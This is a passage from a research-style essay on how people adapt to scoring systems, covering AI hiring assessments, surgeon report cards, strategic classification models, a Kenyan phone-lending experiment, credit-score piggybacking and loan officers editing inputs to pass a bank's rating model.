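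In the first main study, with 513 participants, the average analytical rating on a seven-point scale was 6.00 for those expecting an AI and 5.59 for those expecting a person, a moderate difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Across four replications, the difference ranged from 0.22 to 0.72. In a field test with 278 applicants for an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork, the averages were 4.41 and 4.02, respectively, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. The field result is weaker evidence because the researchers couldn't fully randomize who saw which advertisement.

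Nothing is at stake when people describe themselves in a hypothetical application, so in a later study 1,789 people competed for places in a real research pool. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they fill the top places and 26 if they fill the bottom ones. The median sum was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18, the midpoint, for people who expected a person. The effect was reliable but small (r = 0.11).

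People seem to shift because they expect an AI to favor analytical traits. Participants in the first study thought an AI would emphasize these traits much more than a person would (5.79 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale), and those who believed this more strongly shifted more. Goergen and colleagues then tried to change this belief. When people first wrote down reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the median returned from 18 to 20, the same as for a human assessor. In another experiment, participants who wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor.

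Keeping a metric secret therefore doesn't stop people from adapting to it. They may guess wrong about what it measures and change their behavior without improving their scores. A reviewer who suspects that an employer is scoring her, but doesn't know how, might make a similar guess about what raises her score. These experiments didn't test reviewers, however, and job applicants have an obvious reason to present themselves favorably.

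Adding a human to the process helped only partly. In the final study, which had 2,370 participants, some learned that an AI would assess them in the early stages and a person would make the final decision. Their median was 19, compared with 18 for those assessed only by AI and 20 for those assessed only by a person. Many employers describe their hiring this way, and the person making the final decision would see candidates who had already adjusted themselves for the AI.

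The adjustment could also affect who gets hired. In one study, some participants described themselves with no assessor. Their average analytical rating was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for those expecting an AI. Both kinds of assessment therefore changed how people ordinarily described themselves, and AI changed it more. If an employer required a rating above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only when an AI assessed them. That figure probably overstates the effect, because some people would cross any cutoff just by answering the same questions twice.

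### Longer captions, and more pasting

People may find it easier to change how they describe themselves than to change their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to caption 20 photographs. They told some participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. Captions competed only with others that had the same kind of grader, so it didn't matter whether a participant thought ChatGPT would be lenient.

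People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds for the other group. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for the other group. Pasting is a sign of outside help, often from an AI tool.

Whether the work got worse is less clear. Almog and colleagues had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave lower marks to people who had expected ChatGPT to grade them (6.05 against 6.32), but the students gave them slightly higher marks (5.07 against 4.97). The researchers' main conclusion, that quality fell, comes from comparing captions of equal length. Those written for ChatGPT scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower, whoever did the grading.

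But the expected grader changed the length of the captions, and both kinds of grader preferred longer ones, so holding length constant removes one way the writers had improved their captions. Telling people that ChatGPT would grade them would have slightly helped an employer who only wanted higher marks from human readers, but not one who wanted careful writing for its length.

The participants also seem to have misjudged their graders. An extra 100 characters was worth about one point from the students and only half a point from ChatGPT, but the researchers suspect that people wrote concisely for the students because they expected humans to prefer it.

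The experiment took place in November 2024, and people's beliefs about what an AI rewards may have changed since. It compared AI assessment with human assessment but had no unassessed group, so it can't show how much being graded at all affected the writers' behavior.

### Surgeons' report cards

Measurement can make people better at their jobs, and some of the best evidence comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Both surgeons and the public could see how each surgeon compared with colleagues.

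Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the state's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Bypass surgery was becoming safer everywhere, so the report cards can't explain the whole decline. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that, among older patients, unadjusted deaths within 30 days fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally.

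A surgeon might improve to keep her patients or because she wants to be good at surgery. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, separated the two motives using Pennsylvania's report cards on surgeons. A surgeon already knew how many of her own patients had died, but not how her record compared with other surgeons' after adjusting for how sick the patients were. She could therefore learn something new about her performance from the report card even where it didn't affect patient demand. Kolstad found that surgeons' response to this new information was four times as large as their response to the profit motive.

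This is evidence against the idea that a score always replaces better motives with worse ones. The surgeons already cared about performing well, and they learned from the score how they were doing. The score also measured something close to what they cared about, since whether a patient survived doesn't depend on the surgeon's opinion or on the formula.

But surgeons could still choose their patients. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania, and 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) followed Medicare patients in both states, including those who never had the operation. They concluded that hospitals and surgeons had selected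 healthier patients, and that the report cards had led to worse health overall, at least in the short run, particularly for the sickest patients.

Hospitals could also change how they described their patients. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% within about two years of the state starting to collect the data. Some of these patients probably had disease that would have gone unrecorded before. But every extra risk factor raised the expected death rate, which made the surgeon's adjusted result look better.

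These findings are compatible. Surgeons may have become better at operating while some of the patients who most needed surgery had more trouble getting it, because the death rate among surgical patients excludes anyone surgeons turned away. An employer who scored AI reviewers against ground truth could have the same problem if reviewers could pass difficult cases to someone else. Assigning cases at random would remove that option.

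### Evidence about private judgment

Most of this research records what people did or how they presented themselves. Surgeons turned patients away, schools moved scholarship money, and job applicants emphasized their logical side. None of them had to change their minds to do so, and the experiments on AI assessment suggest that many participants didn't. When Goergen and colleagues reassessed people at least four days later with a different assessor, people presented themselves as more analytical if they had moved from a human to an AI, and less analytical if they had moved from an AI to a human. A real change in how people saw themselves would not have reversed so easily. A single short assessment is also a poor test of value capture, which Nguyen says can take years.

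The reputation surveys come closer to testing judgment. Respondents are supposed to assess other institutions from their own knowledge, much as an overseer assesses a case, and their answers are confidential. Bastedo and Bowman (2010) found that published US News college rankings affected how college leaders later rated each other, even after allowing for earlier ratings and changes in the colleges' measured quality. The leaders may have learned something real from the rankings, or used them to fill in for colleges they hardly knew. Either way, US News counted their opinions as separate evidence of quality in the next ranking, although those opinions partly repeated the last one.

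## When does adapting to a classifier improve people, and when does it only fool the classifier?

Some of the law schools' responses to their ranking were hard to classify as improvement or gaming. Mathematical models sort such responses by the effort or money they take, the benefit they bring, and whether they change the outcome the score is meant to measure.

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about each case, called features, to sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "reject". *Strategic classification* is the mathematical study of what happens when people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with a school that notices students from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school starts to favor such students, parents can buy an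 attic full of unread books, and the number of books no longer predicts much. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### The best response

The model is a game with two players, a designer and a person whom the designer wants to classify:

1. The designer publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection.
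2. The person, whose features are x, may change them to y at a cost c(x, y).
3. The classifier sorts the person by the new features. The designer is right if the result matches the person's true class, which depends on the original features.

The person's best response is the y that maximizes

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is a gain of 2. So a person whom the classifier already accepts doesn't move, and anyone else moves only if the easiest route to acceptance takes less than 2 units of effort.

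The designer goes first and knows the costs, so she can work out how people would respond to any rule before choosing one. When each state has its own price, as a shelf of books does, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a rule whose accuracy is as close to the best possible as she likes. But for costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly.

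Nothing the person does in this model changes her true class. The books remain unread, and all adaptation is gaming by assumption.

### A cutoff of 640

Suppose a lender scores applicants, approval is worth 2 to each of them, and raising a score by 20 points costs 1. An applicant will pay to raise their score by up to 40 points. The lender wants people whose true score is at least 600. If it publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone above 560 can get in. If it publishes 640, people who start at 600 or more can reach the cutoff, but for anyone lower, reaching it costs more than approval is worth.

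*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for scores that are weighted sums of features. The designer takes the cutoff she would use if nobody adapted and adds the largest score increase people would pay for, which here gives 600 + 2 × 20 = 640. An applicant at exactly 600 gains nothing by moving to 640, since the move costs the full 2. Shrivastava and colleagues assume the applicant moves anyway. Hardt and colleagues assume the applicant stays, so the lender would set the cutoff just below 640.

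The lender now makes no mistakes, but an honest applicant with a true score of 610 has to spend 1.5 to get a loan she already deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs the *social burden*. It is the least a qualified person would have to spend to win acceptance, averaged over all qualified people, including those who need to spend nothing. If qualified applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 800, the lender's choices look like this:

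| Published cutoff | Unqualified applicants who get in | Qualified applicants who must pay | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | true scores of 560 to 600 | none | 0 |
| 620 | true scores of 580 to 600 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 640 | none | 20% | 0.20 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general, as long as becoming a better prospect gets harder the further a person has to go. Any rule more accurate than the ordinary cutoff also increases the social burden, and the most accurate rule imposes more of it than any less strict one. They argue that institutions should often choose a rule between the ordinary cutoff and the most accurate one. In the table, a cutoff of 620 keeps out half the range of unqualified applicants and imposes a quarter of the burden.

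The burden also falls unevenly. If some applicants pay twice as much for each point, their burden at 640 is 0.40, and those with true scores between 600 and 620 will not find it worthwhile to raise their scores to 640, so the lender loses good customers. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 credit scores and found that, among people who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The gap between the two groups' burdens widened as they raised the cutoff in a simulation.

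### When effort changes the outcome

An applicant might also raise her score by becoming more likely to repay. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2020) allowed for this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their model, a person divides her effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more features. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and can only choose how much weight to give each feature.

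Suppose a student has a few hours to divide between studying and cheating. An hour of study adds 3 points to her exam and 3 to her homework. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 5 points to the exam, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework. If only one of the two counts toward her grade, she cheats on that one. If both count equally, an hour of study earns 6 points and an hour of either kind of cheating earns 5, so she studies even if the teacher never catches anyone cheating.

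But if an hour of study added only 2 points to each, no choice of weights would make her study. The returns to study, as fractions of the returns to cheating, have to add up to at least 1. With 3 points they add up to 3/5 + 3/5 = 6/5, but with 2 points only to 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any scoring rule that never penalizes a better feature can produce a given mix of effort, a simple weighted sum can too, so a more complicated rule of this kind wouldn't help.

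### Causes and mere signs

To reward studying, a teacher has to know that studying produces learning. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) show more generally in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires working out which features cause the outcome. For example, children with more books at home may get better grades only because parents who read also help with schoolwork. In that case, buying books would not improve a child's grades.

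*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses loans as an example. Higher income might make a person more able to repay, while education might only be a sign of a comfortable background that makes both education and repayment more likely. In that case, a lender who rewards income gets better borrowers, but rewarding education leads more people to earn diplomas without reducing defaults.

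They prove that, under fairly strong conditions, a classifier using only causes can make no errors once people have adapted. Suppose that everyone above a certain income repays, and that below it an unrecorded circumstance, such as help from relatives, can decide the matter. If the lender requires that income and the borrowers in doubt can all reach it, everyone it approves will repay. The rule also stays accurate if applicants become more determined, because their extra effort goes into earning more. When these conditions fail, ignoring signs such as education discards useful information about the unrecorded circumstances. Using causes alone is then better only if people would otherwise fake the signs enough to outweigh that loss.

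Góis and colleagues are also more hopeful about applicants than Milli and colleagues, who assumed that effort never changes the outcome. An applicant who games her way into a loan may later default and suffer for it. When that harm is counted, she can be better off with a lender who anticipates her behavior. But the experiments behind this finding use synthetic data, and it is unknown how often the finding holds for real borrowers.

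The best cutoff in the cutoff example also changes. Shrivastava and colleagues show that it lies between 600 and 640 if people who raise their scores become as reliable as those who already had such scores. A cutoff somewhat above 600, where an applicant is as likely to default as to repay, is worthwhile because it leads people to reach a safer score. But the assumption about reliability is demanding. It suits a training course that teaches a real skill, but not unread books.

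*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) also finds that strict rules work well when people's effort really improves them. For example, an exam cutoff that is too high for some qualified students produces no errors if they can all study enough to reach it. The paper's definition of error leaves out the effort these students have to make, which is what Milli and colleagues measure. Two analysts could therefore agree on the effects of a strict cutoff but disagree about whether it is harmless, because only one of them counts that effort as a harm.

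### Tests that people take more than once

Gaming a test often takes less effort than improving, and a person who faces only one test will choose whichever takes less. Repeated testing can make improvement the easier choice, because skill carries over to later tests while a trick has to be performed again. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of tests in which a person moves up a level if she passes, moves down if she fails, and stays where she is if the classifier's confidence is too low to decide. Her skill fades by a fixed proportion each round unless she renews it.

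Suppose she needs to show 10 points of skill in every round. Each point takes 3 units of effort to gain by improving or 2 to fake by gaming, and she keeps 80% of her real skill from one round to the next. Gaming takes 20 units every round. Improving takes 30 in the first round, but she then starts the second with 8 points and needs only 6 units to regain the other 2. Over two rounds, improving takes 36 units and gaming takes 40.

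A person who considers only the current round will still game the test. Huang and colleagues therefore ask how to space the tests so that real improvement is the better strategy over time. They find that each test should be only a little harder than the last, so that the next step of real effort stays worthwhile. If the steps are badly chosen, gaming remains the better strategy, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels. Their proofs compare someone who never games with someone who never improves, but in their simulations never gaming also beat random mixtures of gaming and improving.

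### Models that change their own data

Organizations often deal with gaming by retraining, or refitting the classifier on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) studied this in *Performative Prediction*, their name for prediction that changes what it predicts. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model θ is in use. A model is *stable* if retraining on D(θ) gives the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that would appear if that other model were in use.

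A lender that keeps correcting its latest mistakes can settle on a cutoff that still admits unqualified people. Suppose applicants can inflate their scores by up to 40 points, and true scores near 600 are equally common. With a cutoff of 600, the lender sees a cluster of people at exactly 600, most of whom default. It raises the cutoff by a point, and applicants inflate their scores to match. This repeats until the cutoff reaches about 620, where half the people in the cluster truly score 600 or more, so rejecting them all would cause as many mistakes as accepting them. The lender still admits unqualified people with true scores between 580 and 600. A cutoff of 640 would exclude them, but the lender would never reach it by correcting its latest mistakes.

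Retraining may also fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges for well-behaved measures of error if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a strong response, in which the most informative of three behaviors was also the easiest to fake. A standard model's average squared error was 0.27 before people adapted and 3,961 afterward. Retraining once reduced the error to 626, and reaching 1.96 took about a thousand rounds. A model built to account for the response from the start had an error of 1.94. When each round used only the latest data, retraining never settled, and the model swung between relying on the faked behavior and ignoring it.

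Adaptation can make a prediction more accurate too. The self-fulfilling law-school rankings were performative in this way.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tested their approach on 1,557 adults. With the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, they built a smartphone app like the lending apps common in Kenya, which set credit limits partly by how people use their phones. Regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash instead. It recorded how participants used their phones, but not the content of their calls or messages, and gave them a new challenge each week.

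In some weeks of the experiment, no payment depended on behavior, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for one particular action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, which showed how easily people could change their behavior. For an extra US cent per text, people sent about 25 more texts a week, while for an extra cent per person called during working hours, they made half a call more. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use led it to classify them as, for example, having a high income. The researchers randomly varied whether the classification rule was standard or designed to account for gaming, and whether participants could see it.

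For income, the standard rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts. The robust rule kept nearly the same weight on calls but cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters, since people could change their texting so cheaply. Across the three traits tested (income, intelligence and overall phone activity), the typical errors in the payments, in dollars, were as follows:

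| | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust rule | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Showing people the standard rule made its error 23% larger. A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports a corresponding loss of 9.3% with the robust rule (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

The experiment is strong evidence that people will game a published rule, and that it helps to measure the costs of gaming in advance. It is weaker evidence of how well such rules would work in practice. Even without gaming, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and average payouts were around $3 a week. Participants also had no way to improve rather than game the rule, because making more calls doesn't raise a person's income.

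Participants also differed greatly in their skill at gaming. Those at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th. This variation matters more than the average amount of gaming. If everyone could raise a score by exactly 40 points, the lender could raise its cutoff by 40 and approve the same applicants. When some can raise it by 20 and others by 50, the lender can't tell from a score of 640 whether an applicant is a good borrower who finds gaming difficult or a bad one who finds it easy.

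### When people don't give the best response

In the lender's model, nobody has a final score between 600 and 640, because everyone who starts there raises their score to exactly the cutoff. Real populations are unlikely to have a completely empty range like this. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) makes this objection and proposes models in which people respond with some error.

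Participants in Kenya made errors when the app asked them to act like high earners but hid the rule. They made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who could see the rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All four estimates are so imprecise that the true changes could be zero, but the pattern fits the behavior of job applicants who emphasized their analytical side for an AI whose criteria they could only guess.

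Even people who know a classifier's rule may not respond to it optimally. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh model people who misjudge how much each feature counts and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. They also found such biases in user studies. These mistakes can help or hurt the organization using the classifier, depending on where the effort goes.

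Predictions that assume people respond optimally can therefore be too high or too low. In the Kenyan experiment, the model predicted an error of $4.66 for the standard income rule once people could see it, but the actual error was $3.87. For all three traits together, it predicted $4.34, and the actual error was $4.93. Milli and colleagues suggest raising a cutoff gradually as people learn how the system works.

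### Secret or published criteria?

The case for secrecy is strongest when a classifier relies on signs that people can fake. A lender can learn from borrowers' outgoing texts only while borrowers don't know that it uses them. Publishing the standard rule in Kenya reduced its accuracy by about a fifth, and a lender with more at stake might lose more accuracy.

But a classifier's rule is hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from its decisions, and Milli and colleagues give the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. Some people also learn a leaked rule before others, so secrecy may favor the well connected. The law may also rule out full secrecy, since the European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic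 of certain automated decisions.

Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate a hidden rule from examples. A strict cutoff works only if qualified people know what score they need. Suppose a lender secretly requires a score of 640, and an applicant with a true score of 610 believes the cutoff is 620. She pays to reach 620 and the lender rejects her, so she has wasted her money and the lender has lost a good borrower. An organization that hides its criteria should not also make them stricter on the assumption that people will adapt to them.

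Organizations often try to avoid the choice by dropping any feature that people can manipulate. *Strategic Feature Selection*, which examines the formulas that set payments to American health insurers, notes that it is not well understood when this improves predictions. Dropping a feature treats it as worthless and the remaining ones as impossible to fake. The robust rule in Kenya instead gave less weight to behaviors that people could change more easily.

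An organization can estimate how much publishing its decision rule would increase error before it decides to publish, because Björkegren and colleagues' method needs data only from the weeks when the app paid for single actions. In their 2020 figures, the method predicted that moving from a hidden standard rule to a published robust one would increase error by at most 4%. The experiment found an increase of 8%, which was still much closer to that prediction than to the 23% someone would have expected from publishing the standard rule.

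There is much less reason to hide criteria that cause the outcome. A student who knows that an exam will cover the whole syllabus can respond by learning the syllabus. Similarly, an employer has less reason to hide that it scores reviewers against ground truth, as long as the reviewers can't find out the answers or choose their cases.

### What the models hold fixed

In nearly all of these models, adapting may change a person's skills or income but not her values. The parent who buys books still knows what an education is. The standard that decides who is truly qualified also stays the same.

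Suppose a reviewer's pay depends on agreeing with a machine. Let x be the verdict she would reach from the case and y the verdict she files. Under the best-response formula, she files the machine's verdict whenever the reward for agreeing outweighs her reluctance to file a verdict she thinks is wrong. Without the reward, she files x again, so the model predicts that gaming ends when the incentive does. The model can't represent a reviewer whose x has moved toward the machine's answer, or one who no longer minds filing a verdict she would once have thought wrong, so it leaves out both value capture and deskilling.

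The fading skill in Huang and colleagues' ladder comes closest to deskilling, but it is the skill of the people taking the tests, and the classifiers that judge them never get worse.

Performative prediction can represent a change in judgment, because D(θ) covers labels as well as features. Suppose a company retrains a model on its reviewers' verdicts, and the reviewers have gradually come to accept the model's mistakes. The new data would contain few recorded errors, so retraining would barely change the model. It would be stable and appear highly accurate, although its true error rate had not improved. The theory can describe this outcome, but it takes people's responses as given, so only evidence about reviewers can show whether it happens.

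## What happened to lenders' judgment when credit scores took over?

In consumer lending, both applicants and lenders adapted to credit scores, whereas models of strategic classification let applicants adapt but hold the judge's standards fixed. The FICO score, the standard American credit score, ranks borrowers by how likely they are to miss a payment or worse in the next two years. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and safer borrowers score higher. The formula uses a person's record of borrowing and repaying but ignores income and savings. Mortgage lenders began to use the score in the mid-1990s.

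### Renting a credit history

A credit card holder can name an *authorized user*, who may use the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's whole history then appears on the authorized user's credit record, including the years before he joined. This follows from a rule that lenders must consider accounts that spouses share, which was meant to help married women, whose joint accounts often appeared only under their husbands' names. Credit records don't show which authorized users are spouses, so scoring models traditionally counted these accounts for all authorized users.

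Around 2007, companies began to sell places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as *piggybacking*. The customer never receives the card or the account number, but his credit score can rise even though his finances haven't changed.

In *Credit Where None is Due?*, the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated how much this could help. They added an imaginary account to each of 232,467 credit records and recalculated the scores with a model designed to resemble commercial ones. The account was 16 years old and had a $15,000 limit, no missed payments and almost no debt. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, where a score of 25 means that a quarter of people score the same or lower. The average score of people with at most two accounts of their own rose far more, from 44.6 to 64.0.

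More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up into the next category, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent missed payments did. Piggybacking helps most when a record contains little else, and much less when the record is bad. These figures are close to upper limits, since a real rented account may be less impressive. The economists also couldn't tell how many people had rented one.

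VantageScore, a rival to FICO, responded by excluding authorized-user accounts, while Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, gave them less weight. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their own model without these accounts, it predicted repayment almost as well. A standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. But the accounts were more informative for people with short or thin records, who also have the most to gain from piggybacking. Excluding the accounts to prevent gaming therefore also discards useful evidence about these people.

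Some ways of raising a credit score also make the borrower a better risk, such as paying off debt or setting up automatic payments for bills he keeps forgetting. Paying a card just before the bank reports the balance, then running it up again, only makes the debt look smaller. Joining another person's account can be a real improvement. Parents add their children to teach them to manage credit, and a child who learns to do so may deserve the higher score, but the credit record doesn't show whether he has learned.

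### What a loan officer knows

A loan officer may learn in an interview that an applicant's employer is about to close, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Economists call this *soft information*, facts and impressions that an officer can't easily document or prove to others. *Hard information*, such as a credit score or a tax return, can pass from one office to another without losing its meaning.

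Before automation, underwriters weighed both kinds of information. From the mid-1990s, most mortgage lenders adopted software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The software uses figures such as the applicant's credit score, the ratio of the loan to the house's value, and the ratio of the applicant's debts to income. If it returns "approve", the lender usually makes the loan without further review. If it returns "refer", an underwriter may collect more information, interview the applicant and judge the whole case. The software's result therefore determines which applicants get a person's full attention. The European Union's highest court has since held that a score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

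Selling loans gives lenders another reason to neglect soft information. Suppose an interview costs $200 and one in 20 interviews reveals a borrower who would cost the loan's owner $10,000. The interview is worth $500 on average, so a lender that keeps all its loans should conduct it. A lender that sells 80% of its loans bears a fifth of the losses, so the interview is worth just $100 to it. Buyers won't pay extra for a careful interview because they can't verify that it took place.

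### Either side of 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for this effect in more than a million subprime home loans made between 2001 and 2006. Securitization means bundling loans together and selling investors a share of the payments. Investors were wary of borrowers who scored below 620, so a loan made to someone with a score of 621 was easier to sell than one made to someone with a score of 619. Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise nearly identical, so if the two groups defaulted at different rates, the likely reason is that lenders examined them differently.

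The researchers focused on loans to borrowers who had provided little or no proof of income or assets, where soft information should matter most. The number of securitized loans more than doubled at a credit score of 620. Loans just above that cutoff defaulted more often within two years than loans just below it, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average of about 5%, although they should have been slightly safer. Fully documented loans also doubled in number at their corresponding cutoff of 600, but their defaults did not change significantly. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

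Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders screened less above 620 but dispute the reason. In 1995 Freddie Mac had told lenders that borrowers scoring above 660 needed only a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance. Lenders' contracts required them to follow such guidance, and the cutoffs were also built into the software, which many lenders used even for loans they meant to keep.

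A lender could sensibly use such a cutoff even if it never sold a loan. In Bubb and Kaufman's model, a detailed review has a fixed cost c, as a share of the loan, and catches a fraction s of the borrowers who would default and repay nothing. The review pays for itself when the chance of default is above c/s. If it costs 1% of the loan and catches half the defaulters, the lender should review anyone whose chance of default is above 2%. This rule makes defaults jump at the cutoff score, from about 1% of loans just below it, where the review removes half the defaulters, to 2% just above it, where the lender does no review.

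The two explanations make different predictions about the share of loans that lenders sell. The main data in the original study contained only securitized loans, so it couldn't show whether this share rose at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans the lenders had kept. For loans made from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, they found these changes at the two cutoffs:

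| Cutoff | Default rate just below | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 660 | 15.3% | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |

Defaults jumped although lenders were no more likely to sell the loans.

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defended a narrower claim, arguing that researchers should analyze the subprime market separately from the market served by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. For subprime loans with little documentation, they found that both the share of loans sold and the speed of sale affected screening. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They found that 18% of the loans in their main sample had passed between the two markets. The Keys team had estimated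 a 1.7-point increase in the share sold for one lender, and Bubb and Kaufman doubted that this could explain a 10-point jump in defaults. The 620 cutoff also kept growing in importance until at least 2010, although private securitization had collapsed in 2008.

Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on where the cutoff came from. Their evidence shows that the jump at 620 can't prove that selling loans harmed screening, though it doesn't rule out that harm. Both sides' findings still support the conclusion that matters most for oversight, that lenders looked less closely at people just above 620 than at people just below it. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders weren't necessarily careless, because they were following instructions about where to look.

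### When the default models failed

A score can also become less accurate because people stop checking the borrowers it ranks. Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants with a certain score would default, and loan officers' interviews screen out five of those 10. A model trained on the 95 approved loans will predict that about 5% of borrowers with that score default. If the interviews then stop, 10% will default, even though neither the applicants nor the formula has changed.

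Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, report that credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3% of the variation in subprime mortgage interest rates in 1997, but almost 50% in 2006. Lenders apparently paid less and less attention to anything else when they set rates.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitized relatively few, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors grew as securitization spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and larger for loans with little documentation than for those with full documentation. In these cases an officer's own inquiries should have been most useful. As a check, they fitted the model to low-documentation loans from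 the early years and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, where its errors averaged about zero.

Falling house prices caused some of the later defaults. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for house prices and refitted the model as new data arrived, about half the prediction error remained. Other changes in who borrowed and on what terms could explain part of the remaining error. Private securitization can't be the only cause of such failures, because default models have also failed when it barely existed.

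Better evidence for the mechanism comes from a controlled experiment in which a bank rewarded loan officers for loan volume. Agarwal and Ben-David's *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* reports that these officers made 31% more loans, that the loans were 15% larger, and that the default rate rose by 24%. The officers gave more weight to hard information, and the bank's default model lost its predictive power. The recorded characteristics of approved borrowers hadn't changed, which suggests that the officers had overlooked warning signs that the records didn't contain.

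An organization could make the same mistake as these lenders if it tests an AI system while people are correcting its inputs or rejecting its worst cases. The test would measure the system and the people together, so it would not show how the system performs once those people stop checking carefully.

### Changing the inputs until the model approves

A bank might try to prevent poor judgment by letting a model decide. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that did this for consumer loans. Its model used only hard information to rate applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cutoff. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they entered the data and could change it and ask for a new rating.

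Officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. At least once a week, managers circulated lists ranking officers by performance. The bank's main systems stored only the last rating for each application, but a little-used system that officers generally didn't know about stored every rating. It gave the researchers a record of 442,255 rating attempts for 242,011 applications.

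In one case, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000 and received a rating of 12, one step short of the cutoff. The officer changed his recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and his recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000. The rating improved to 11, which was enough. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

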